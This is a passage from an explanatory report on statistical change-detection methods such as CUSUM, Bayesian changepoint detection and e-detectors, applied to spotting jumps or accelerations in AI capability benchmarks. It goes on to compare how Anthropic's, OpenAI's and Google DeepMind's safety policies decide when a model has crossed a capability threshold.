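| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

With a false alarm about every 40 checks, CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in 4.4 checks on average, while a Shewhart chart, which judges each reading alone, takes 6.3. Part of that gap arises because CUSUM gives false alarms slightly more often. Lowering the Shewhart threshold to 1.94 standard deviations gives both charts a false alarm every 39 checks on average, and the Shewhart chart then takes 5.8 checks to detect the shift. For a shift of four standard deviations, both methods nearly always raise the alarm on the first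 check, so combining readings has almost no advantage.

CUSUM helps much more when false alarms have to be rare. With the stricter charts, it detects the shift of one standard deviation after about 10 checks instead of 44, but takes two checks instead of 1.2 to detect the shift of four. The larger shift takes two checks because S has to reach 5, and a reading four standard deviations up adds only 3.5 after subtracting k. Lucas and Saccucci found that the exponentially weighted chart performs about as well as CUSUM.

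The number of indicators a monitor watches determines which half of the table applies to AI. Someone who checks one index every quarter and accepts one false alarm a decade can allow one every 40 checks, so an elaborate chart helps little. If they follow 41 benchmarks separately and still want only one false alarm a decade overall, each benchmark can give one only every 1,640 checks or so. A Shewhart chart would then take about 78 checks to detect a shift of one standard deviation on one benchmark, while CUSUM would take 11 or 12.

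Even 11 quarters is nearly three years. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), gives an example that shows how much these methods depend on plentiful data. The average of a series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings, a change too small to see by eye, and CUSUM detects it 60 readings later. That delay is two months with daily readings but would be 15 years with quarterly ones.

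### What the optimality theorems prove

Page designed CUSUM by intuition. Lorden proved in 1971 that its worst-case delay is nearly the shortest possible when the interval between false alarms is very long. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proved that for any chosen interval, long or short, no rule has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM with its threshold set to produce that interval.

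Lorden's analysis also gives a formula for the delay. If γ is the average number of checks between false alarms, then for large γ

delay ≈ ln γ / I

where I is the information per reading, meaning the average amount that one reading after the change adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For normal noise and a shift of δ standard deviations, I = δ²/2. A shift half as large therefore takes about four times as long to detect, and so does the same shift with twice the noise.

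This is an approximation for long intervals. It is not a lower bound at the intervals in the table, as SAS Institute's figures for a shift of one standard deviation show.

| Checks between false alarms | 39 | 118 | 335 | 931 | 2,553 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from the formula | 7.3 | 9.5 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 15.7 |
| Actual delay of CUSUM | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 12.4 |

The formula overestimates the delay by about three checks throughout. The theorem guarantees only that this error shrinks relative to the delay as delays get longer. For a shift of four standard deviations and an interval of 39 checks, the formula instead gives a delay of 0.46 checks, which is too low because an alarm requires at least one reading.

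The formula correctly describes the tradeoff between false alarms and detection delay. Each step along the table makes false alarms nearly three times rarer but delays detection by two more checks. That is a short wait if checks are frequent, but six months if they come once a quarter.

The theorem implies that no other statistic can achieve a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM when the noise is independent and the monitor knows the baseline and the size of the shift. The monitor can then get a faster alarm only by accepting more false alarms, checking more often or making each reading more informative. For a small shift, halving the noise, for example by running more independent tasks, shortens the delay more than any refinement of the chart could.

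"Best" here means best by Lorden's criterion. Xie and colleagues mention another criterion, the chance of catching a change at the first reading, and the Shewhart chart is better by that measure. For a shift of one standard deviation, with false alarms every 39 checks, the Shewhart chart has a 17% chance of raising an alarm at the first reading after the shift. CUSUM starting from zero has a 7% chance, because that reading has to be 2.5 standard deviations above the old baseline. When a late alarm is worth little more than no alarm, the Shewhart chart is the right choice, even though its average delay is longer.

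### When nobody knows how large the jump will be

Choosing k for a CUSUM requires guessing the size of the shift. When false alarms are frequent, a wrong guess delays detection only slightly. In SAS Institute's table, a CUSUM set for a shift of two standard deviations (k = 1, h = 1) has a false alarm every 35 checks and detects a shift of one standard deviation in 4.75 checks, barely longer than a CUSUM designed for that shift. The added delay grows as false alarms become rarer. With k = 1.5 and one false alarm in 550 checks, a CUSUM takes 21 checks to detect the same shift, while one designed for it takes only about nine with a similar interval between false alarms.

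The generalised likelihood ratio method doesn't require a guess at the size of the shift. For each possible changepoint, it finds the shift that best fits the readings since then and calculates how much better that shift explains them than no change does. If the noise is normally distributed, the baseline is known, and the last m readings average d standard deviations above it, the evidence for a change just before those readings is md²/2. The monitor calculates this for every m and raises an alarm when the largest value exceeds a threshold.

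In the worked series, the largest value comes from the last five readings, which average 0.96 standard deviations above the baseline and give 5 × 0.96²/2, or 2.3. The method therefore estimates that the change began with the first of those five readings and raised the average by 0.96 standard deviations. A single reading four standard deviations above the baseline would score 8. The same statistic can therefore detect a large jump from the latest reading alone and a small lasting shift from many readings together.

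Trying every combination gives noise more chances to look like a change, so the alarm threshold has to be higher, which delays detection. Lorden showed that this extra delay becomes a negligible share of the total delay as the interval between false alarms grows, but it may not be negligible at 40 checks. Engineers also object that the calculation gets longer with every reading. Xie and colleagues describe versions that use only a limited window of recent readings. Computing time is not an obstacle with only a few dozen AI models to consider.

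The main alternative to using the best-fitting jump size is a mixture, which averages the likelihood ratios over many sizes, with weights that the monitor chooses. This is a sensible way to use a rough idea of how large jumps are, such as a belief that most are between one and four standard deviations.

### A running probability of change

Policymakers may find a probability easier to use than an alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, give a method for calculating one after every reading. It keeps a list of possible run lengths, where the run length is the number of readings since the last changepoint, and a probability for each. When a new reading arrives, the calculation goes as follows:

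1. For each run length, use only the readings in that run to predict the new one. A run that has only just begun has no readings, so its prediction comes from prior assumptions.
2. Multiply the probability of each run length by how well it predicted the reading.
3. Move a fraction H of the total to a run length of zero, to allow for a changepoint before the next reading, and make every other run one reading longer.
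4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

H is the hazard rate, the chance of a changepoint at each step. At an expected rate of one change in 250 readings, H is 1/250.

After a jump, runs that began before it predict the new readings badly, so probability shifts to the short runs. The monitor can then calculate the chance that something changed within, say, the last three readings. Albert Shiryaev proved, as Xie and colleagues recount, that raising an alarm when the probability of a change passes a threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. This holds if the change is equally likely at every step and the monitor knows that probability and the distributions of readings before and after the change.

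With few readings, the answer depends heavily on H. Suppose the old level is well established and, after a change, the new one could plausibly lie anywhere within several standard deviations of it (a normal distribution with a spread of four). One new reading then gives these probabilities that a change came just before it:

| Reading, in standard deviations above the old level | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
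| One change expected in 20 readings | 8% | 47% | 96% |
| One change expected in 250 readings | 0.6% | 6% | 64% |

Two people who agree about the noise and the data could still report probabilities of change of 47% and 6% because they assume different hazard rates. A long record with many changepoints would show which rate was closer to the truth. Adams and MacKay had such records: 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, three years of daily share returns, and 111 years of weekly counts of coal-mining disasters. For AI capability, the hazard rate is mostly a matter of opinion. A Shewhart line also reflects somebody's view of how often to expect trouble, so this is no reason to reject the method. But anyone who publishes a probability of change should publish the hazard rate with it.

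Adams and MacKay also assume that the level after a change doesn't depend on the level before it. This assumption suits layers of rock better than AI models, which rarely get worse.

### Alarms with weaker assumptions about the noise

All these methods need the noise distribution, or at least a good approximation to it. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) drops much of that requirement. An e-detector is a running quantity M whose expected value, as long as nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of checks so far, whenever the monitor decides to stop. The monitor chooses an interval, such as 40 checks, and raises an alarm when M reaches 40.

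False alarms then come at least 40 checks apart on average, because M is at least 40 when the alarm goes off and its expected value at that point is at most the expected number of checks.

Suppose that at every check, a gambler bets a new pound that a change has just happened and keeps any money from earlier bets staked. Each reading changes the gambler's total from M to L × (M + 1), where L is the factor by which the reading multiplies the stakes. L must average no more than 1 before a change, so the bets are fair or worse and the gambler can't expect to hold more than the total staked. Reaching £40 without a change therefore takes at least 40 checks on average.

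Shin and colleagues try this on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They track the points difference in each game. Its average and spread varied from season to season, so no standard model fits it well. They assume only that the difference never exceeds 80 points and that a weak team loses by at least one point on average. With the line set at 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

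A CUSUM that relies on the guarantee needs its line at ln 40, or 3.7, to be sure of 40 checks between false alarms, although a line of 2 achieves nearly that when the noise is normally distributed. The higher line slows detection. By SAS Institute's figures, a CUSUM with a line between 3 and 4 takes 6.4 to 8.4 checks to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 4.4 for a line of 2. Shin and colleagues recommend the summed version in the gambling example because it is never slower than the CUSUM version at the same line.

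Large jumps also take longer to detect when the monitor doesn't know how noisy the readings are. Suppose the indicator is a percentage score that averages at most 40 before a change, and the monitor assumes nothing else about it. The most aggressive bet that keeps the guarantee sets L to the score divided by 40. If the score jumps to 60 at the start of monitoring, L is 1.5 and M goes 1.5, 3.8, 7.1, 12.2, 19.8, 31.2 and 48.3. The alarm comes at the seventh check, whereas a monitor that knows the noise is only 5 points needs one check.

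An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the monitor can average one designed for small jumps with another designed for large ones. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) adds that the number of e-detectors needed depends on the alarm line and on how far apart the distributions before and after the change are. Shin and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which limits the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. This would suit a decision that an organisation can take only once, but the delay grows slowly with the time before the change.

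### How AI data depart from the assumptions

CUSUM is optimal only if the monitor knows the baseline. A factory can take hundreds of readings from a machine in good order before it starts monitoring, but a developer that releases a frontier model every quarter gets eight readings in two years. A baseline estimated from four readings has a standard error of half the noise's standard deviation. If the estimate is too low by that much, every normal reading looks half a standard deviation too high, and the interval between false alarms falls from 39 checks to 10. If it is too high by the same amount, the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows from 4.4 checks to 10. With 16 readings, which take four years to collect at one per quarter, the standard error is half as large. An estimate too low by that smaller amount gives 18 checks between false alarms, and one too high by it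 gives a delay of 6.3 checks.

The size of the noise is also uncertain. An estimate from eight readings is typically off by about a quarter. If the true noise is that much larger than the estimate, an alarm line set to give one false alarm in 44 checks will give about one in 17. Shin and colleagues write that without a stable, known baseline or plenty of historical data, computing a tight alarm line, or even a valid one, can be hard.

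AI indicators also rise all the time, so there is no fixed baseline to measure from. Fitting a trend line and monitoring the gap between each reading and the line makes the problem worse, because the effect of any error in the slope grows as the line extends into the future. For a straight line through eight equally spaced readings, the standard error of the line itself is 0.8 standard deviations one check ahead and 1.2 four checks ahead, by which point the baseline is less certain than the new reading. At the next check, the combined error of reading and line is 1.3 standard deviations, so a jump of four would still stand out but a shift of one would not.

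Evidence of an acceleration is easier to accumulate than evidence of a small jump, at least in principle. If the rate of improvement rises by b standard deviations per check, the gap from the old trend widens by b at every check, and the total information after n checks is about b²n³/6. Halving the acceleration therefore lengthens the detection delay by a factor of only about 1.6, whereas halving a jump quadruples the delay. If an indicator with noise of 4 points starts gaining one extra point per check, b is 0.25 and the information reaches ln 40 after six or seven checks.

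That calculation assumes the old slope is known. The slope of a line through eight readings has a standard error of 0.15 standard deviations per check, and an error in the slope produces the same widening gap as an acceleration. The assumed acceleration of 0.25 is only 1.6 times that standard error. Doubling the record to 16 readings reduces the standard error almost threefold, if the trend was steady throughout. The length of the record before the change therefore matters as much as the choice of detector. Refitting the line after every release doesn't help, because the new readings pull the line towards them and shrink the gap.

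Changes to the tests can look like jumps. A detector running on METR's published time horizons would have registered a jump for GPT-5 when METR enlarged its task set, although the model had not changed. The monitor should rescore the old models on the new tasks and restart the chart. If the old models are no longer available, or rerunning them costs too much, the monitor loses the history and has to re-estimate the baseline from a few readings. In a field where tests saturate within a year or two, the monitor may never have more than a few readings to estimate it from.

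Errors that persist from one reading to the next are most harmful to methods that accumulate evidence. Successive models from one developer share data, training methods and sometimes a base model, so if one suits a test unusually well, the next probably will too. Suppose each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. A sum of many readings then has three times the variance it would have with independent errors. A CUSUM designed for independent noise will give false alarms far more often than intended, because a few high readings in a row look just like a small lasting shift.

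Xie and colleagues describe a generalised CUSUM that allows for such dependence by comparing each reading with the value predicted from earlier ones. If the correlation is known, false alarms return to their intended rate. But the information per reading falls to a third, so the delay in detecting a small shift roughly triples. The correlation is also nearly impossible to estimate from eight readings. Detection of a large jump is delayed much less, because the first reading after the jump already lies well outside what earlier errors could explain.

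The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues do not require independent or identically distributed readings. Their basketball method allows the spread and shape of the noise to change from game to game, but it still requires that, before a change, the expected value of the next reading stays at or below the baseline whatever the earlier readings were. Persistent errors break that condition, because after one erroneously high reading the next is likely to be high too. The monitor can restore the guarantee by setting the baseline high enough to cover such runs of high readings, but it will then miss any real improvement smaller than that added margin.

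## How well do these methods work on records of AI progress?

Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting accelerations in AI progress. They first ran it on a simulated history in which the pace doubled at a known time, measuring how long it took to detect the change, and then ran it on real benchmark scores.

### A test on simulated models

In the settings that Ho and colleagues give as examples, 600 AI models appear at random times over ten years, together with 30 benchmarks. Apart from noise, capability rises in a straight line until the start of 2027 and twice as fast after that. The benchmarks keep getting harder at the old pace. Each model takes a random quarter of them, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%. The detector has only the remaining scores to go on, and works in four steps:

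1. Estimate every model's capability from its scores, using the formula behind the ECI.
2. Keep the frontier models, meaning those more capable than any before them.
3. Fit a line with one bend, placing the bend wherever the fit is closest.
4. Raise an alarm if the slope ratio exceeds a set value, such as 2.

With moderate noise, the alarm came two to three months after the pace doubled. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The main text and the appendix list different settings, so it is not entirely clear which conditions these averages cover.

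The effect of noise is close to what theory predicts. The evidence for an acceleration grows with the cube of the number of readings, so the detection delay should grow with the noise to the power of two-thirds, which means that eight times the noise should make the delay four times as long. The same formula predicts that detecting an eightfold acceleration should take about a quarter as long as detecting a doubling, but in the simulations the two took almost the same time. Ho and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. One likely reason is that the method needs a few frontier models after the bend before it can estimate a second slope, however steep that slope is.

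The detector also raised many false alarms. In simulated histories with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose the chance that progress has recently sped up is 20% before an alarm, and the detector never misses a real acceleration. An alarm then raises the chance to only 40%, or to 64% with the lowest false alarm rate and 32% with the highest. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. They describe the method as ad hoc and suggest replacing it with proper sequential tests, the family that includes CUSUM.

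The delay of two to three months is probably optimistic too. The simulation produces 60 models a year, all close to the frontier. At the example noise setting, they typically differ from the trend by only about a month of progress. Most real models are well behind the frontier when they come out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which only 17 set a new record, so a real monitor gets about one useful reading a quarter.

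### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues then ran the detector on real scores. It placed the bend in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it (these are the units of the original index, in which GPT-5 is about one unit above GPT-4). The slope ratio was 1.95, just below the 2 needed to trigger an alarm. The detector therefore raised no alarm, even though the data included 19 months of faster progress, running to 17 November 2025 according to Ho's accompanying blog post.

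The alarm line at 2 was badly placed for detecting a doubling, because if the true ratio is exactly 2, noise will put about half of all estimates below the line. A line at 1.5 would have caught the change but produced even more false alarms. The estimated ratio also depends on which data are included. It fell to 1.7 when Ho and colleagues added the sparse scores from before 2023.

Epoch AI's analysis is good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence about when or by how much. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the 17 record-setting models, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. In the best fit, the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85. To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data and refitted the lines. The 90% interval ran from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for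 the date of the bend. The bent line beat a single straight one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the penalty for extra parameters.

A forecaster who missed the change would have made a noticeable error. Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models. They chose that date as the worst case because OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month. These models work through a problem in writing before answering, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecast that followed the slower of Epoch AI's two slopes from April 2024 would have been 9.5 index points too low when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, or about seven months of progress at the new pace.

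### Why a recent bend is hard to see

A bend is easiest to detect with many readings on both sides of it, because slopes are estimated from differences between readings. If the bend is near the end of a record, few readings follow it, and an error in any one of them changes the estimated slope a lot.

The table is for a record of 17 equally spaced readings with independent noise and a monitor that already knows where the bend would be. It shows the smallest change in slope that would reach two standard errors, measured in noise standard deviations per reading.

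| Readings since the bend | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest detectable change in slope | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

With only one reading after a change in slope, the change has to be almost six times as large to be detected as it would in the middle of the record. In Epoch AI's data, the slope rose by about 7 points a year, or 1.8 points per reading. Judging from the goodness-of-fit figures, the readings differ from the fitted lines by about 3 points, so the change was about 0.6 standard deviations per reading. A change of that size takes four readings, or a year, to detect. It would have taken slightly longer in practice, because there were fewer than 17 readings in early 2025. A monitor using this method could have been confident about the April 2024 change only in the spring or summer of 2025.

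The problem is harder when the date of the bend is unknown. The last two or three readings of any noisy record often look steep by chance, and an analyst who tries every date will find the one where chance makes the bend look largest. Epoch AI guards against this by ruling out bends in the first and last tenth of the dates. That prevents many false alarms, but the method then cannot detect a very recent acceleration.

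### Eight curves and four indicators

A bent line can fit the data better than a straight one just because progress is speeding up smoothly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several smooth curves. The fastest-growing smooth curve was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

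Epoch AI fitted the curves to four indicators: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the actual scores over the next six months. It then added one observation at a time, repeating the process until the data ran out, and chose the curve with the smallest average error. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, resembles real forecasting because each prediction uses only earlier data.

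With so few models, one unusual release could determine which curve ranks first. To check for this, Epoch AI left out each observation in turn and also counted as one of the best any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 observations or fewer, a curve needs to beat the winner in only one trial to qualify. The check therefore gives a rough idea of which curves are close to the best, and Epoch AI does not present it as a formal test.

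Three of the indicators showed an acceleration, and two separate lines fit those three best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves fit individual indicators nearly as well, so the data are not enough to determine the exact shape.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained them for these conditions. The record also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real bend. The other three indicators consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on such tasks, and progress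 elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

The pair of lines also relies on hindsight. By 2026, it was well known that reasoning models were worth treating separately. Someone monitoring AI progress in September 2024 had one or two of these models, and would have had to decide whether they were outliers or the start of a new trend.

### Jump or acceleration?

An analyst who fits a line with one bend can mistake a jump for an acceleration. In the example below, the indicator rises by 1 point at every check, plus an extra 6 points at the ninth.

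| Check | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Best line with one bend | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 12.3 | 14.7 | 17.1 | 19.4 |

The two parts of the line have to meet, so the line cannot jump. The best fit bends between the sixth and seventh checks, more than two checks too early, and then climbs 2.4 times as fast as before. A detector with an alarm threshold of 2 would report an acceleration. Only later readings would reveal the mistake. At the thirteenth check, the fitted line predicts 21.8, but the indicator reaches only 19.

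Monitors need to distinguish a jump from an acceleration because a jump calls for stronger safeguards now, while an acceleration also leaves less time to prepare for every later model. Anthropic's safety policy also uses a slope ratio, so it could lead to the same confusion. Fitting separate lines that need not meet avoids this problem. Epoch AI did this in April and found both a jump and a faster pace in 2024.

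The same effect may explain why the trend seems to change before reasoning models appeared. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the bend in METR's time horizons falls in February or March 2024, half a year before OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model trained to reason in this way. If reasoning models brought a jump in September 2024, a bent line would place the change several months too early, as in the example.

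Reasoning models can't fully explain the speedup, because the post also notes that several non-reasoning models lie on the faster trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, had a time horizon of almost 19 minutes in June 2024, compared with less than 7 for GPT-4 Turbo, released that April. Similarly, Epoch AI's figures for the ECI frontier show that the best score of a non-reasoning model rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. The early flat stretch is uncertain, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 121 to 130. Even so, progress seems to have started speeding up before reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI says that the split between reasoning and other models is not clean, because developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

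### The plateau that did not come

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data, arguing that progress might soon level off. They assume that each new technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then flattening. If one technology takes off as another flattens, and the two multiply each other's effects, total progress can look exponential for years. Progress levels off when the last S-curve flattens, unless someone makes another breakthrough.

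Ge and colleagues model a time horizon as

horizon = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

where B is the quality of the basic model, R is the quality of its reasoning training (zero for models without any), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. B and R each follow an S-curve over time. In the fitted model, the growth of B began to slow in November 2024, and that of R was due to slow in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Ge and colleagues also fitted one S-curve directly to the horizons, and its midpoint fell in June 2025.

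The single S-curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint. The best models in mid-2025 had horizons between one and a half and two hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of less than four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours, with a wide uncertainty interval. It was not in Ge and colleagues' data. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month their article came out.

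The two-part model stayed consistent with the data for longer. From 9 June 2026 until at least early August, no new model beat the ECI score of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both came within 1.5 points. This pause came at about the date of the predicted plateau, but two months without a record is not unusual. GPT-6 Astra later scored 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol in Lee's figures. By November, METR's highest horizon had reached 27 hours.

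Part of that rise comes from changes in METR's task set. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and the enlarged set, and found that the new set stretches the logarithmic scale by about 20%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. A fourfold gain on the old tasks would therefore appear as roughly 5.3-fold on the new ones. From GPT-5 to the best models of November 2026, the horizon grew about 7.6-fold on the newer scale. If the same stretch applies to METR's latest tasks, removing it leaves growth of about 5.4-fold. Doubling every seven months, the exponential trend that Ge and colleagues thought too optimistic, would have given about 4.5-fold growth, so progress was faster than either forecast.

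Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They compared the curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and their models had more parameters than METR's. They measured the errors in minutes, so the few longest horizons dominate the comparison. Continued growth may mean that a new breakthrough has started another S-curve, as a defender could argue. But if every continued rise counts as a new S-curve, a monitor cannot use the theory to predict when growth will stop.

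The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. It accepted that horizons were doubling about every three and a half months, but attributed this to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which started from a small share of computing budgets and could not keep growing so fast for long. The author's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's figures showed no sign of one by November 2026, though it could still come in 2027.

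### Two measures of the same runs

AI progress may have accelerated further since then, and the evidence for this depends heavily on what the monitor measures. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 AI models design experiments in AI research and interpret the results. Each model had 40 hours on one graphics processor for each of eight tasks, and a separate AI system wrote all the code. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and the best expert's result served as the standard.

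Jaffe and Sherburn scored these runs in two ways. The compute multiplier compares how much processor time the model and the expert need to reach the same result. It doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months). The performance multiplier compares the final results and ignores the time taken. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant bend, since chance alone would produce a bend as large as the observed one about one time in eight.

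Both measures can be right even when they show improvements of very different sizes, because results improve quickly at the start of a run and slowly at the end. Suppose the expert scores 0.9 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that needs all 40 hours to reach 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. If the next model reaches 1.0 in 40 hours, its multiplier is 1. The final score has risen by 11%, but the compute multiplier has quadrupled. The compute multiplier is more useful for estimating how much AI could speed up research, and the final score for judging how good the results are.

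Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* found a similar split in METR's data. The usual time horizon was still climbing steeply in early 2026, but the version that requires 80% success seemed to have returned to its old slope after OpenAI's o3. Some took this as a sign that noise was inflating the usual time horizon.

Jaffe and Sherburn handled the statistics more carefully than earlier analyses did. They tested the bend against a trend with no bend, and they let the bend's date vary each time they resampled the data, so the interval for the new doubling time includes the uncertainty about when the change happened. They used only eight tasks, so the scores of individual models remain very uncertain. The tasks are also small and easy to check compared with research at a leading developer.

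The bend also remains when the compute multiplier is measured against the ECI instead of time. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7-point rise in the index before December 2025, and with every 4.6-point rise afterwards. The index kept rising at about 14 points a year through the first half of 2026, so a monitor who followed only the index would have missed most of the change.

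## How do developers' safety policies decide that a capability threshold has been reached?

A developer has to decide within weeks which safeguards a new model needs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are published policies for making this decision. Each sets capability thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons.

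| Policy | What prompts a test | How often | Is one result enough? | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable or riskier | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses in between | No fixed rule; the company weighs all its evidence | No number |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A new frontier model, or a large gain in an existing one | No fixed interval | Sometimes; an automated test can also lead to a deeper investigation | No number |
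| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Regular testing of its strongest models | No fixed interval; more often if progress speeds up | An early alert leads to further assessment | Meant to cover growth until the next test |

All three companies began with more mechanical rules and later dropped them.

### Testing by compute

Early policies used effective compute to decide when to test models. This measure combines training computation with improvements in algorithms. If a new model performs as well as the old design would have with four times the training computation, its effective compute is four times as high. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests at every fourfold rise. OpenAI's first policy required them at every doubling, and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold rise.

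How long such a rise takes depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, threefold from extra computation and threefold from better algorithms. At that pace, effective compute doubles in just under four months, quadruples in seven and a half, and grows sixfold in almost ten. If progress were twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, these times would halve. A compute rule therefore makes testing more frequent when effective compute grows faster, which a calendar rule cannot do.

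Anthropic also wanted its tests to raise an alarm while a model had only one-sixth of the effective compute expected to make it dangerous. If a model narrowly passed without raising the alarm, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. But Anthropic (2026), in a review first published in October 2024, admits that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this margin, because its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It considered the risk small while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

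A safety margin measured in compute gives little protection if a skill can appear without much extra compute. Which of Zhao and colleagues' equally large models learned long addition depended on chance, so two models with equal effective compute could be on opposite sides of a threshold.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic planned to calculate effective compute from a weighted combination of tests in fields such as coding and science. A jump in a single field would look smaller in the combined figure, as it does in any composite index.

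The calculation also applied to models straight after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning (further training that shapes the model's behaviour), better prompts and new tools can all add capability later. Anthropic had no way of converting those gains into compute, so it separately required full tests once three months' worth of such improvements had accumulated.

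Developers had to rely on that calendar rule to trigger tests for some of the largest gains of the period. The first reasoning models, in September 2024, got much of their new ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining. If a developer had made the same advance on an existing pretrained model, the compute rule would not have required a test.

### Fewer tests, but better ones

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late, and some of the tests had not used basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in writing or picking the best of several attempts. Anthropic says the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods.

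Whether this was a good trade depends on the size of the change to be detected. Halving the number of tests doesn't make a small change harder to detect if better technique cuts the error of each test by about 30%. Any competent test would reveal a large jump, but the average wait for the next test doubles from one and a half months to three. Poor technique also makes every model look weaker than it is, and testing more often doesn't correct that.

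Version 2.2 allowed about another month to finish testing and decide, so a gain from fine-tuning could go unexamined for about seven months. At the current pace, a time horizon grows almost fourfold in that period. Delays were usually shorter because Anthropic tested its main new models before release. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time.

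In the same revision, Anthropic gave up on setting the tests in advance. It had found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, and that preset tests could miss new risks. From then on, the company had to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which it had not applied to any earlier model. The safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could give such help, though it said it had not established that the model could.

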